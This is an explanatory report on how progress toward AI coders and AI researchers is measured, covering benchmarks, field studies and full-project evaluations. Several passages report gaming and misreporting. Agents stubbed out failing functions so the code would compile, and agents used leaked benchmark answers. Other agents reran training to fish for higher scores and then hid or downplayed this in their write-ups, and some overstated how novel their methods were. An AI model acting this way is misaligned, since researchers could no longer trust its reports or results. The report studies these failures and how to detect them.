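Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four.

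Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release, and that people still supply much of this effort. The two are poor substitutes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human effort to match. At 0.25, their formula becomes:

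G = (θ × A^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here A is the growth in output at one stage, G is the resulting growth at the next stage if human effort there stays the same, and θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

Developers can spend the time they save writing code on reviewing it, and the formula doesn't account for this. If the gain disappears during review or integration, that suggests AI can't yet do the whole job, because both are engineering tasks. Low use of new apps is much weaker evidence of this, because people have limited time for apps, however good the code is. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for themselves.

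### Patches that pass tests

Automatic tests miss some problems that human reviewers catch. In March, METR (2026) published an experiment in which four maintainers from three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

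METR adjusted the scores because maintainers disagree about what good code is. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Acceptance rates may also have risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR includes only record-setting models.

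The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But benchmark scores at that time were about double the share of bugs an agent could fix unaided.

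### Eleven days to port Bun

Averages can hide what the best models do when skilled engineers use them. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, his widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he supervised up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 at a time. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

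This is strong evidence that agents can handle a large codebase, one of the gaps that Lifland and Jurkovic listed between benchmarks and a superhuman coder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the new version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" the switch.

Sumner estimates that the agents did about 6,000 hours of an engineer's work in 264 hours, which made the group about 23 times as fast as one engineer. But the 64 agents ran for nearly 17,000 agent-hours in total, so each did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer. Many of them were checking one another's work. The definition of a superhuman coder requires each agent to be 30 times as fast as an engineer. The cost advantage is clearer, since 6,000 hours at $100 an hour would come to $600,000, compared with $165,000 for the agents, though that figure leaves out Sumner's own time.

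A port suits AI unusually well because the old program already specifies what the new one should do. Nobody had to decide which features to build or guess what a user meant. Bun's tests, which made more than a million checks, were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. Willison calls this "a crucial enabling factor". The work also divided neatly into 1,448 files, and the Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through.

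The agents still needed an expert. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before the port began, then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. At one point they interfered with one another's saved work. At another, when asked to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He corrected their instructions each time.

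The tests didn't catch every bug the port introduced. There were 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. About 4% of the new code is in blocks where Rust's usual memory-safety checks don't fully apply, and those checks were a main reason for the move. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account of Anthropic's model isn't independent.

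### Signs of a superhuman coder

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. By contrast, a company with a superhuman coder would release changes within hours of a request. Old codebases would benefit as much as new ones, and human review could shrink without more failures turning up months later. If releases still lagged behind code, managers would complain about a shortage of ideas, computing power or customers rather than reviewers.

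The weaker milestone, the automated coder, would have a simpler sign. Software work would continue at its usual pace with all the engineers away. Doubled output doesn't show that AI has reached this milestone, because engineers and AI produced it together, and output might fall sharply without the engineers.

A common reply is that organisations adapt slowly, so their output lags behind what AI can do. He and colleagues cite a good precedent. Companies that bought computers between the 1970s and the 1990s became more productive only after reorganising their work and training their staff. The gains at the company in their study also grew over many months. Their data end in April 2026, before the release of the strongest current models, so the field evidence probably understates what AI can do now.

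But slow adaptation can't explain everything. A superhuman coder could also review code and repair old systems, so much of the review bottleneck would disappear without any reorganisation. A cautious company might still keep its reviewers until it had good reason to trust the system. Many developers on GitHub, however, can publish their own projects without asking anyone, and releases still rose by only 30%. Sumner could also act quickly, and he had tests that settled most questions about whether the code was right. Most software projects lack comparable tests, which is probably a bigger obstacle than slow management.

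If slow adaptation were the main cause, the gap between code and releases should narrow as people gain experience, even if the models didn't improve. None of these studies can test that, because the models kept improving while the developers were learning to use them.

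## Research skill: definition and automatically scored tests

If an AI system wrote all of a company's code, the company's researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run. The next milestone in *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher, can make those decisions too. It does everything the best human AI researcher does, but faster and in many copies. The AI Futures Project describes it as a system that can fully automate AI research and development, "making all human researchers obsolete".

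Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI uses these phases to classify its agents' work. A superhuman coder would do most of the building and running. Deciding what to work on depends on research taste, as does much of the design and analysis, since a researcher who misreads one result will probably choose the wrong experiment next.

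### Putting a number on taste

The AI Futures Project defines research taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Suppose a median researcher needs 300 experiments to find an improvement that the best researcher would find in 100. The best researcher then gets three times as much value from each experiment. For a company that can't buy more computing power, replacing the median researcher with the best one is like tripling the number of experiments it can run.

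An AI system gets the same percentile on this scale as the human researcher whose experiments are equally valuable on average. A system at the 50th percentile chooses experiments as well as the median researcher, and a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best one. Percentiles can't measure how far a system exceeds the best human, so the project defines its next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, as a system that is ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median. If the gaps are ratios and the best researcher's experiments are three times as valuable as the median researcher's, the system's experiments would be nine times as valuable as the best researcher's.

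Any figure for taste is partly a guess, because measuring it directly would be very expensive. Several researchers would each have to spend the same computing budget on the same problem many times, since one lucky experiment can outweigh a long run of sensible choices.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that takes fewer resources. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had chosen the wrong next step. It gave several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

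Anthropic had chosen moments when the human did badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common in a working day, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion roughly 40% of the time, but nobody knows the real mix. The judge also had information about the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. The improvement between models is more informative than either score because both models were tested on the same moments, but there were so few moments that a 13-point rise is only about twice its standard error.

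### OpenAI's intern and researcher

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an automated research intern as a system that people can direct to do well-defined research tasks, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. This definition could become a good test if it specified how often the system has to succeed, on what range of tasks, and with how much help. OpenAI acknowledges that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute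 the claim, but outsiders can't tell from the definition what result would.

The second goal is harder to test. OpenAI describes the automated AI researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Today's agents arguably do some of this already. The description includes no comparison with human researchers, and it is much easier to meet than the standard for a superhuman AI researcher, which would leave no research job for a person to do.

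OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which are the decisions that depend most on taste. Its 2028 goal would be much easier to check if OpenAI stated which of these decisions the system is supposed to take over.

### RE-Bench

Tests that a program can score are far more precise. RE-Bench has seven tasks like those engineers at AI companies commonly do, such as writing scripts to train models or speeding up existing training code. In one task, the agent has to use small training runs to work out how best to set up a larger run. In another, it has to build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations.

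Each task comes with a starting solution, which scores 0, and METR has a strong reference solution, which scores 1. An agent that gets halfway between the two scores 0.5, and one that beats the reference scores more than 1. This puts results measured in seconds and results measured in prediction error on a common scale, although a rise from 0 to 0.5 may be much easier than one from 0.5 to 1.

People's median score rises from 0.12 with two hours to 0.66 with eight, probably because they spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code and waiting for their first results. A short time limit favours agents, which read the code in seconds and start experimenting almost at once, but people catch up when given more time. Most real research projects last at least a month, and an eight-hour comparison can't establish who would be ahead by then.

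Lifland and Jurkovic considered five of the tasks saturated once an agent averages a score of 1.5 on them and costs no more than a person would. That score is better than about 95% of human attempts, roughly what they think the best human would average, and close to the estimated maximum average of 1.67. In April 2025 they fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI results and predicted saturation in 2026.

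It's hard to say whether that prediction came true, because AI companies now mostly report other tests and there appears to be no comparable public score for a late-2026 model. Results on similar tasks suggest that current models would easily beat the eight-hour human median, but it's unclear whether they would reach 1.5.

### Kaggle competitions and published papers

MLE-bench compares agents with a much larger group of people. OpenAI built it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. *MLEvolve* (2026), which presents one of the better agents, says that an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the competitions in under two hours and 38 in two to ten hours, while the other 15 would take longer. Agents usually get 24 hours. A program grades their predictions and finds where they would have placed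 on the human leaderboard. The main score is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal, which means finishing in the top 10% of a contest with 1,000 or more teams, or in the top 40% if there were fewer than 250.

The comparison with people is imprecise because the agents were scored on different test data. Kaggle doesn't release its hidden test data, so OpenAI made new tests by splitting the public training data. The models' training data may also have included the winning solutions, many of which are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that OpenAI used a plagiarism detector to look for copying.

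Scores on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* have risen quickly. The best agent won medals in 16.9% of competitions when the benchmark came out in 2024, and the top entry on the leaderboard had reached 77.8% by February 2026. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for its own harness with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 73.3% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The DeepSeek model cost $3,054 to run and Opus cost $38,370, so a good harness can more than make up for a cheaper model. Each figure comes from a single run through the benchmark. For its own system, *Praxist* also reports the highest-scoring graded attempt that passed its checks on each task, which favours a system that makes many attempts.

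Medals can be a poor way to rank agents. In one comparison in *MLE-World* (2026), one agent won six gold medals and another won three. But the second submitted a valid entry 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the first, and placed more than ten percentile points higher on average. Many medals also come early. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal on 35 of the 75 tasks within four hours and eventually won one on 54, counting its best result from several runs.

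OpenAI has since built a revised version with 72 problems, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The new version replaces saturated or uninformative tasks with ones from 2025 and 2026. It ranks each solution against a set of strong AI-generated solutions instead of comparing agents with people. This probably separates good agents better than medals do, but the score no longer shows whether an agent is superhuman.

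PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is closer to research. An agent gets a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results by writing all the code itself. A language model grades the work against a detailed rubric, because a simple program couldn't. In OpenAI's original tests, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning who had two days to work outscored the best agents.

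Agents have improved a great deal at similar tasks. According to Anthropic, their success rate on CORE-Bench, which supplies the paper's code, was about 20% in 2024, and they had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. OpenAI reports results on a harder test by SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, in which agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing a paper takes skill, but the original researchers have already done the part that needs taste.

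### Training code that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

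The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up, and the code that trains its largest models presumably has far less waste left to remove. Comparing models with each other is more useful, because they all started from the same code. Comparing them with people is useful too, but Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a month. Mythos Preview is superhuman compared with a day's work by a skilled researcher, but it is unclear whether it would beat everything a good team could eventually do.

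OpenAI has a similar test, NanoGPT, in which an agent has one H100, a powerful AI chip, and must train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI scores it with the formula

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. On the same scale, Anthropic's speedups of 3, 4 and 52 times would be 67%, 75% and 98%. The two companies' tasks are different, so these figures don't compare their models. Mythos Preview looks 17 times as good as Opus 4 when the results are reported as speedups, and 31 percentage points better when they are reported on the percentage scale.

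A system can be superhuman at this kind of work even with quite poor taste in ideas. Suppose one in 50 of an agent's ideas works and one in five of a researcher's does. If each test takes little time and compute, the agent can try 500 ideas and find ten good ones while the researcher tries ten and finds two. If each test takes a week and a large share of the company's chips, and both can run only ten, the researcher still finds two and the agent will most likely find none.

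Speeding up a small training script is close to the first situation, because each attempt is quick and produces a clear number. Large training experiments are closer to the second, and their results are also often ambiguous. OpenAI similarly says that NanoGPT does not demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the scale of its leading models.

### Questions chosen in advance

In all of these tests, someone other than the agent chooses the question and decides what counts as success. The tests OpenAI uses to track AI self-improvement give agents varying amounts of freedom, but most of them share this limit.

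| Test | What the agent has to do | What earns full marks | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality in less time | Training in zero seconds, which is impossible | Best human solution, 72.38% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw model's score on a chosen benchmark within five hours | Matching an existing tuned version of the model | The tuned version |
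| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems | Beating every solution in an AI-generated set | None |
| Research debugging | Diagnose 41 real problems from OpenAI's experiments | Solving all of them | OpenAI's researchers, who took hours to days |

PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent the most choice. The agent has to select the training data and methods, interpret the first results and decide what to try next, which takes some taste. But the score is capped at 1, which the agent reaches by matching the tuned version, so the test could not detect a superhuman result.

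The debugging test is the most realistic. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of its 41 problems, which was below OpenAI's provisional threshold for "High" self-improvement capability. In six of the problems, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI system, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for. These six specify the problem least. But a researcher had already noticed and solved every problem in the set, so the test cannot measure whether a model can find problems that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, which would be more valuable.

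Anthropic reasonably replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, are years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude now does this work well. If so, a system with mediocre research taste could still do most of the work of AI research.

AI could do the work that takes up most of the hours in research, but someone still has to decide what to scale up. A bad decision can waste months of computing power, which fast, cheap coding can't recover. Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Results were also much less impressive on METR's evaluation-design task, which has no right answer, than on the tests in this section.

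### Gaming the metric

A scoring program can reward only what it measures, and agents often find ways to raise their scores without doing the intended work. In one MLE-bench competition, entrants predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. According to OpenAI, the data includes a field for the giver's username, if known, which reveals the outcome. An agent that looks for useful patterns in the data will find this one whether or not it is trying to cheat, and human contestants look for such leaks too.

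OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal answers in this way, and it marks leaderboard entries whose developers report that their agents used leaked answers. The 77.8% entry is marked, and the best unmarked entries scored 61.3%. Four of the 75 competitions can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, so these leaks explain no more than a third of the 16.5-point gap.

Screening for cheating can change scores by as much as the difference between two agents. Li and colleagues rejected 90,423 of their system's attempts, and on nine tasks they had to replace its best result with one from a clean run, which lowered the medal on four of them. A separate screen for severe cheating left Claude Code with no accepted score on five tasks, which counted as no medal. Li and colleagues' system finished with 60 medals and Claude Code with 55, so the two would have tied if Claude Code had won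 medals on those five tasks without cheating.

The problem gets worse as agents improve, because a system that gets better at finding faster code also gets better at finding mistakes in the scoring. Scores are therefore least trustworthy for the strongest systems, which are the ones that matter for a milestone. Hidden tests and separate graders help. In PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI uses a language model to look for forbidden strategies, such as training on the test questions, and scores attempts that use them as 0. Like METR's usual rule for time horizons, this scoring can understate an agent's ability, so testers could also report the share of flagged attempts and rerun those tasks after closing the loophole.

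Metric gaming also matters for research taste, because part of a researcher's job is noticing when a measure is misleading. A good researcher whose training code started running 52 times as fast would first suspect an error in the timer. None of these tests gives an agent extra credit for reporting a flaw in its own score, though it would be easy to plant such a flaw and count how many agents report it.

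## Tests of complete research projects

In a complete research project, the agent has to find an idea, design experiments that could prove it wrong, decide when to give up on it, and write an honest account of what happened. The result is also harder to check. A timer can confirm that a training script runs faster, but readers of a paper about a new method need to know whether the comparison was fair, how many earlier attempts failed, and whether somebody else had the idea first.

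Several groups tested agents on complete research projects in 2026. The agents did badly when success required a new idea or a well-judged experiment, but they did well in one study where known methods were good enough and benchmarks could score every attempt.

### Reinventing a recent method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can match a recent advance in machine learning that it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The advance to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one AI chip, to invent a post-training method (a way to train an existing model further) that would beat a strong baseline. They had no internet access and had to come up with the ideas,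 write the code, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's brought a small one, which on a generous reading was 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. The lower figure is fairer because anyone with time for the slower method could instead have run a faster one for longer. Even the 15% seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to.

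Both agents also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best results. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating or confusion, but the transcripts show that both models recognised the effect on their scores, so confusion seems less likely.

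The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had contributed little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models' reasoning showed they had used. Poor judgement may explain part of this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A researcher would have to check every claim in such write-ups, which takes away much of the benefit of delegating the project.

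While Epoch AI was finishing the study, two newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never attributed its method to existing work. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, which was known to work, but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also ran Fable 5 with the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

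These results come from one target paper, and another method might be easier to reinvent. The choice of target also favours the humans, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded. Many research teams with the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably find nothing as good. InnovationEval therefore compared agents with a successful human project, which is a higher standard than a typical one, and they fell well short of it.

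### Unpublished questions

Another way to test agents is to submit their papers to scientific conferences, and a few AI-written papers have been accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why acceptance is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

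Kirgis and colleagues instead used a method they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. The questions did not hint at promising approaches. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, and full web access.

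The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to the original authors'. One agent produced a potentially interesting finding. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

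The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The main problem was the agents' judgement about experiments. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, said it was "a huge leap" for the agent to try a few signals from inside the model and conclude that no such signal was useful.

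Small experiments often miss real effects. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard 70% of its good ideas. The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unused, so they could have run better experiments.

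The agents could ask other AI systems to review their papers, and the built-in reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The AI reviews identified many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case companies could use AI reviews to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

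Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents reported their results fairly honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A likely reason is that InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, while these agents had to write a paper in which a negative result was acceptable. The main runs also used a different model, which may explain part of the difference.

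Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail on two out of two about 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. However, neither paper was close to acceptance, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's Codex harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. Some of the faults, such as exceeding the page limit, are easy to fix, but abandoning good ideas on weak evidence is probably much harder to fix.

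### Larger sets of research problems

FrontierML, which the start-up Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, covers more problems and newer models. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that agents have 12 hours and access to H100 chips for each of 25 machine-learning challenges. The agents have to devise their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation then scores the final model or method. This is a useful compromise because agents can't improve their scores by trial and error against the real test, yet grading still doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

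None of the five models reached the benchmark's "high-performance" level on any challenge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These results are hard to interpret because Radar Digital doesn't explain the scale or mention any human attempts, and the high-performance level may be out of reach for most researchers in 12 hours. For example, one challenge is to pre-train language models without backpropagation, the method by which nearly all neural networks learn, and people have looked for a good replacement for decades.

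According to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026), the company has two people and sells AI research agents, so it has a commercial interest in how they appear in the benchmark. It has published 15 of the challenges with full records of the agents' work, which lets outsiders check the results. But future models may train on that material, so only the other ten can remain a clean test.

Other experiments found that agents rely heavily on standard techniques. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents each had 12 hours and eight H200 chips to improve existing machine-learning methods on 25 scientific tasks. They mostly used the same general engineering tools and rarely used ideas specific to the scientific problem. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the winning changes were refinements to the optimiser,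 the part of the program that adjusts the model's weights. Such refinements can help a lot, but agents that depend on them will struggle where the standard techniques have already been tried.

### Beating researchers' ideas on alignment

The most favourable evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done partly at Anthropic. The researchers asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared its results with the others before trying again.

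Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

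The agents reduced all ten problems. The leading methods also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. In separate tests on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

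Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. That is a severe handicap under this scoring rule, since neglecting one benchmark reduces a score to zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The participants may also not have been the strongest alignment researchers. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best one appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. The bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality.

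A fairer test would let the humans run experiments too, or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts. The study is good evidence that agents can beat researchers when the agents get many tries and the researchers get only one, but it is weak evidence that agents have better ideas.

### Why a clear measure of success helps

The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The harnesses and questions differed, but the most important difference was probably feedback. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt, so a poor idea did little harm and the next attempt could build on whatever had worked. An agent trying to understand personas got no such score and had to judge for itself whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong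 or that the experiment was too small.

Another result supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let agents choose the starting point in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. With 150 quick, scored attempts, the starting point matters little. Quick tests can likewise make up for poor research taste when agents speed up training code.

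People had still done some of the hardest work in advance by deciding what to measure, and the agents benefited from benchmarks that other researchers had spent years developing. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements didn't carry over to new tests. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to measure.

A clear measure isn't enough on its own, since InnovationEval also had one. Its agents had to beat a strong baseline with something new, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents started from models with much room for improvement and could adapt published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, which built on earlier research. Computing power doesn't explain the difference either, since their roughly 150 half-hour training runs per problem come to about 75 GPU-hours, a fortieth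 of what each InnovationEval agent had.

The study also includes an early test of whether an AI system can help train a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

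### A test that could be repeated

None of these studies gives a clear pass mark for a research-skill milestone, but together they suggest how to build a test for one. The test would need new questions each time. Testers could collect them from researchers whose papers are finished but not yet public, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and retire each question once its paper appears. They would also have to search the agents' transcripts for signs that a model already knew the answer, as Epoch AI did with GPT-6 Astra. Some sets will be harder than others, so testers should run at least one older model on every new set. If the older model's score rises too, the questions have become easier.

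The judges should be experts on the question who don't know which papers AI wrote. The original authors know the subject best but would recognise their own work, so a separate human team could work on the same question with the same resources as the agent. The original authors would then grade both papers, with names removed and formatting standardised. The human team would also provide the baseline missing from InnovationEval and from Kirgis and colleagues' study. This would be expensive, but without a human baseline nobody can tell whether an agent failed because it lacks research skill or because the question was too hard for the time allowed.

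Both sides would need the same limits on chips, money and time, fixed in advance. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite unclear drafts. This is reasonable when testing the best an agent can do, but it would be unfair in a contest. Testers should also decide beforehand how many runs each agent gets, and report all of them.

Honesty needs a separate score, because an agent can produce a useful method and still describe it misleadingly. The simplest check is to retrain the final method several times with new random seeds, which would expose a result that depended on lucky reruns. Testers can also compare the paper with the logs to find experiments and sources the agent left out. As a safeguard, Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe each method before seeing its results and did not let them change the description afterwards, while a monitor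 checked that the code matched it. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

The number of questions limits what such a test can show. If an agent failed on 20 different questions, testers could be 95% confident that its success rate on similar questions was below 14%. But careful grading is slow. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs from their experiments, according to their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. At around 50 hours per paper, grading one paper for each of 20 questions would take 1,000 hours. Automatic screening could reduce this by rejecting papers with irreproducible results before an expert reads them.

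A test for a superhuman AI researcher would need human teams that include the best people in the field. The agent would also have to choose its own research questions, whereas people supplied them in all of these studies. Experts could assess this ability by ranking questions from agents and human researchers without knowing who proposed them. Their rankings might be poor, since it often takes years to find out which questions were worth asking.

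## How much AI research AI already does

Tests of complete research projects are slow and expensive, and so far they cover only a few questions. Researchers at AI companies also use agents every day, and records of that use are a second way to track these milestones. The records cover real work, but the companies own nearly all of them and decide what to count and publish.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, in four groups, for tracking how much AI research AI does and the consequences.

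| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams | What AI can do under controlled conditions | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| Staff surveys | Self-reported time savings; AI's part in major decisions | Things that no log captures, such as who had an idea | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
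| Operational records | How researchers spend their hours; defects in AI-written work; attempts by AI systems to sabotage research | What happens in everyday work | Costly to collect, and someone has to define a defect or an attempt |
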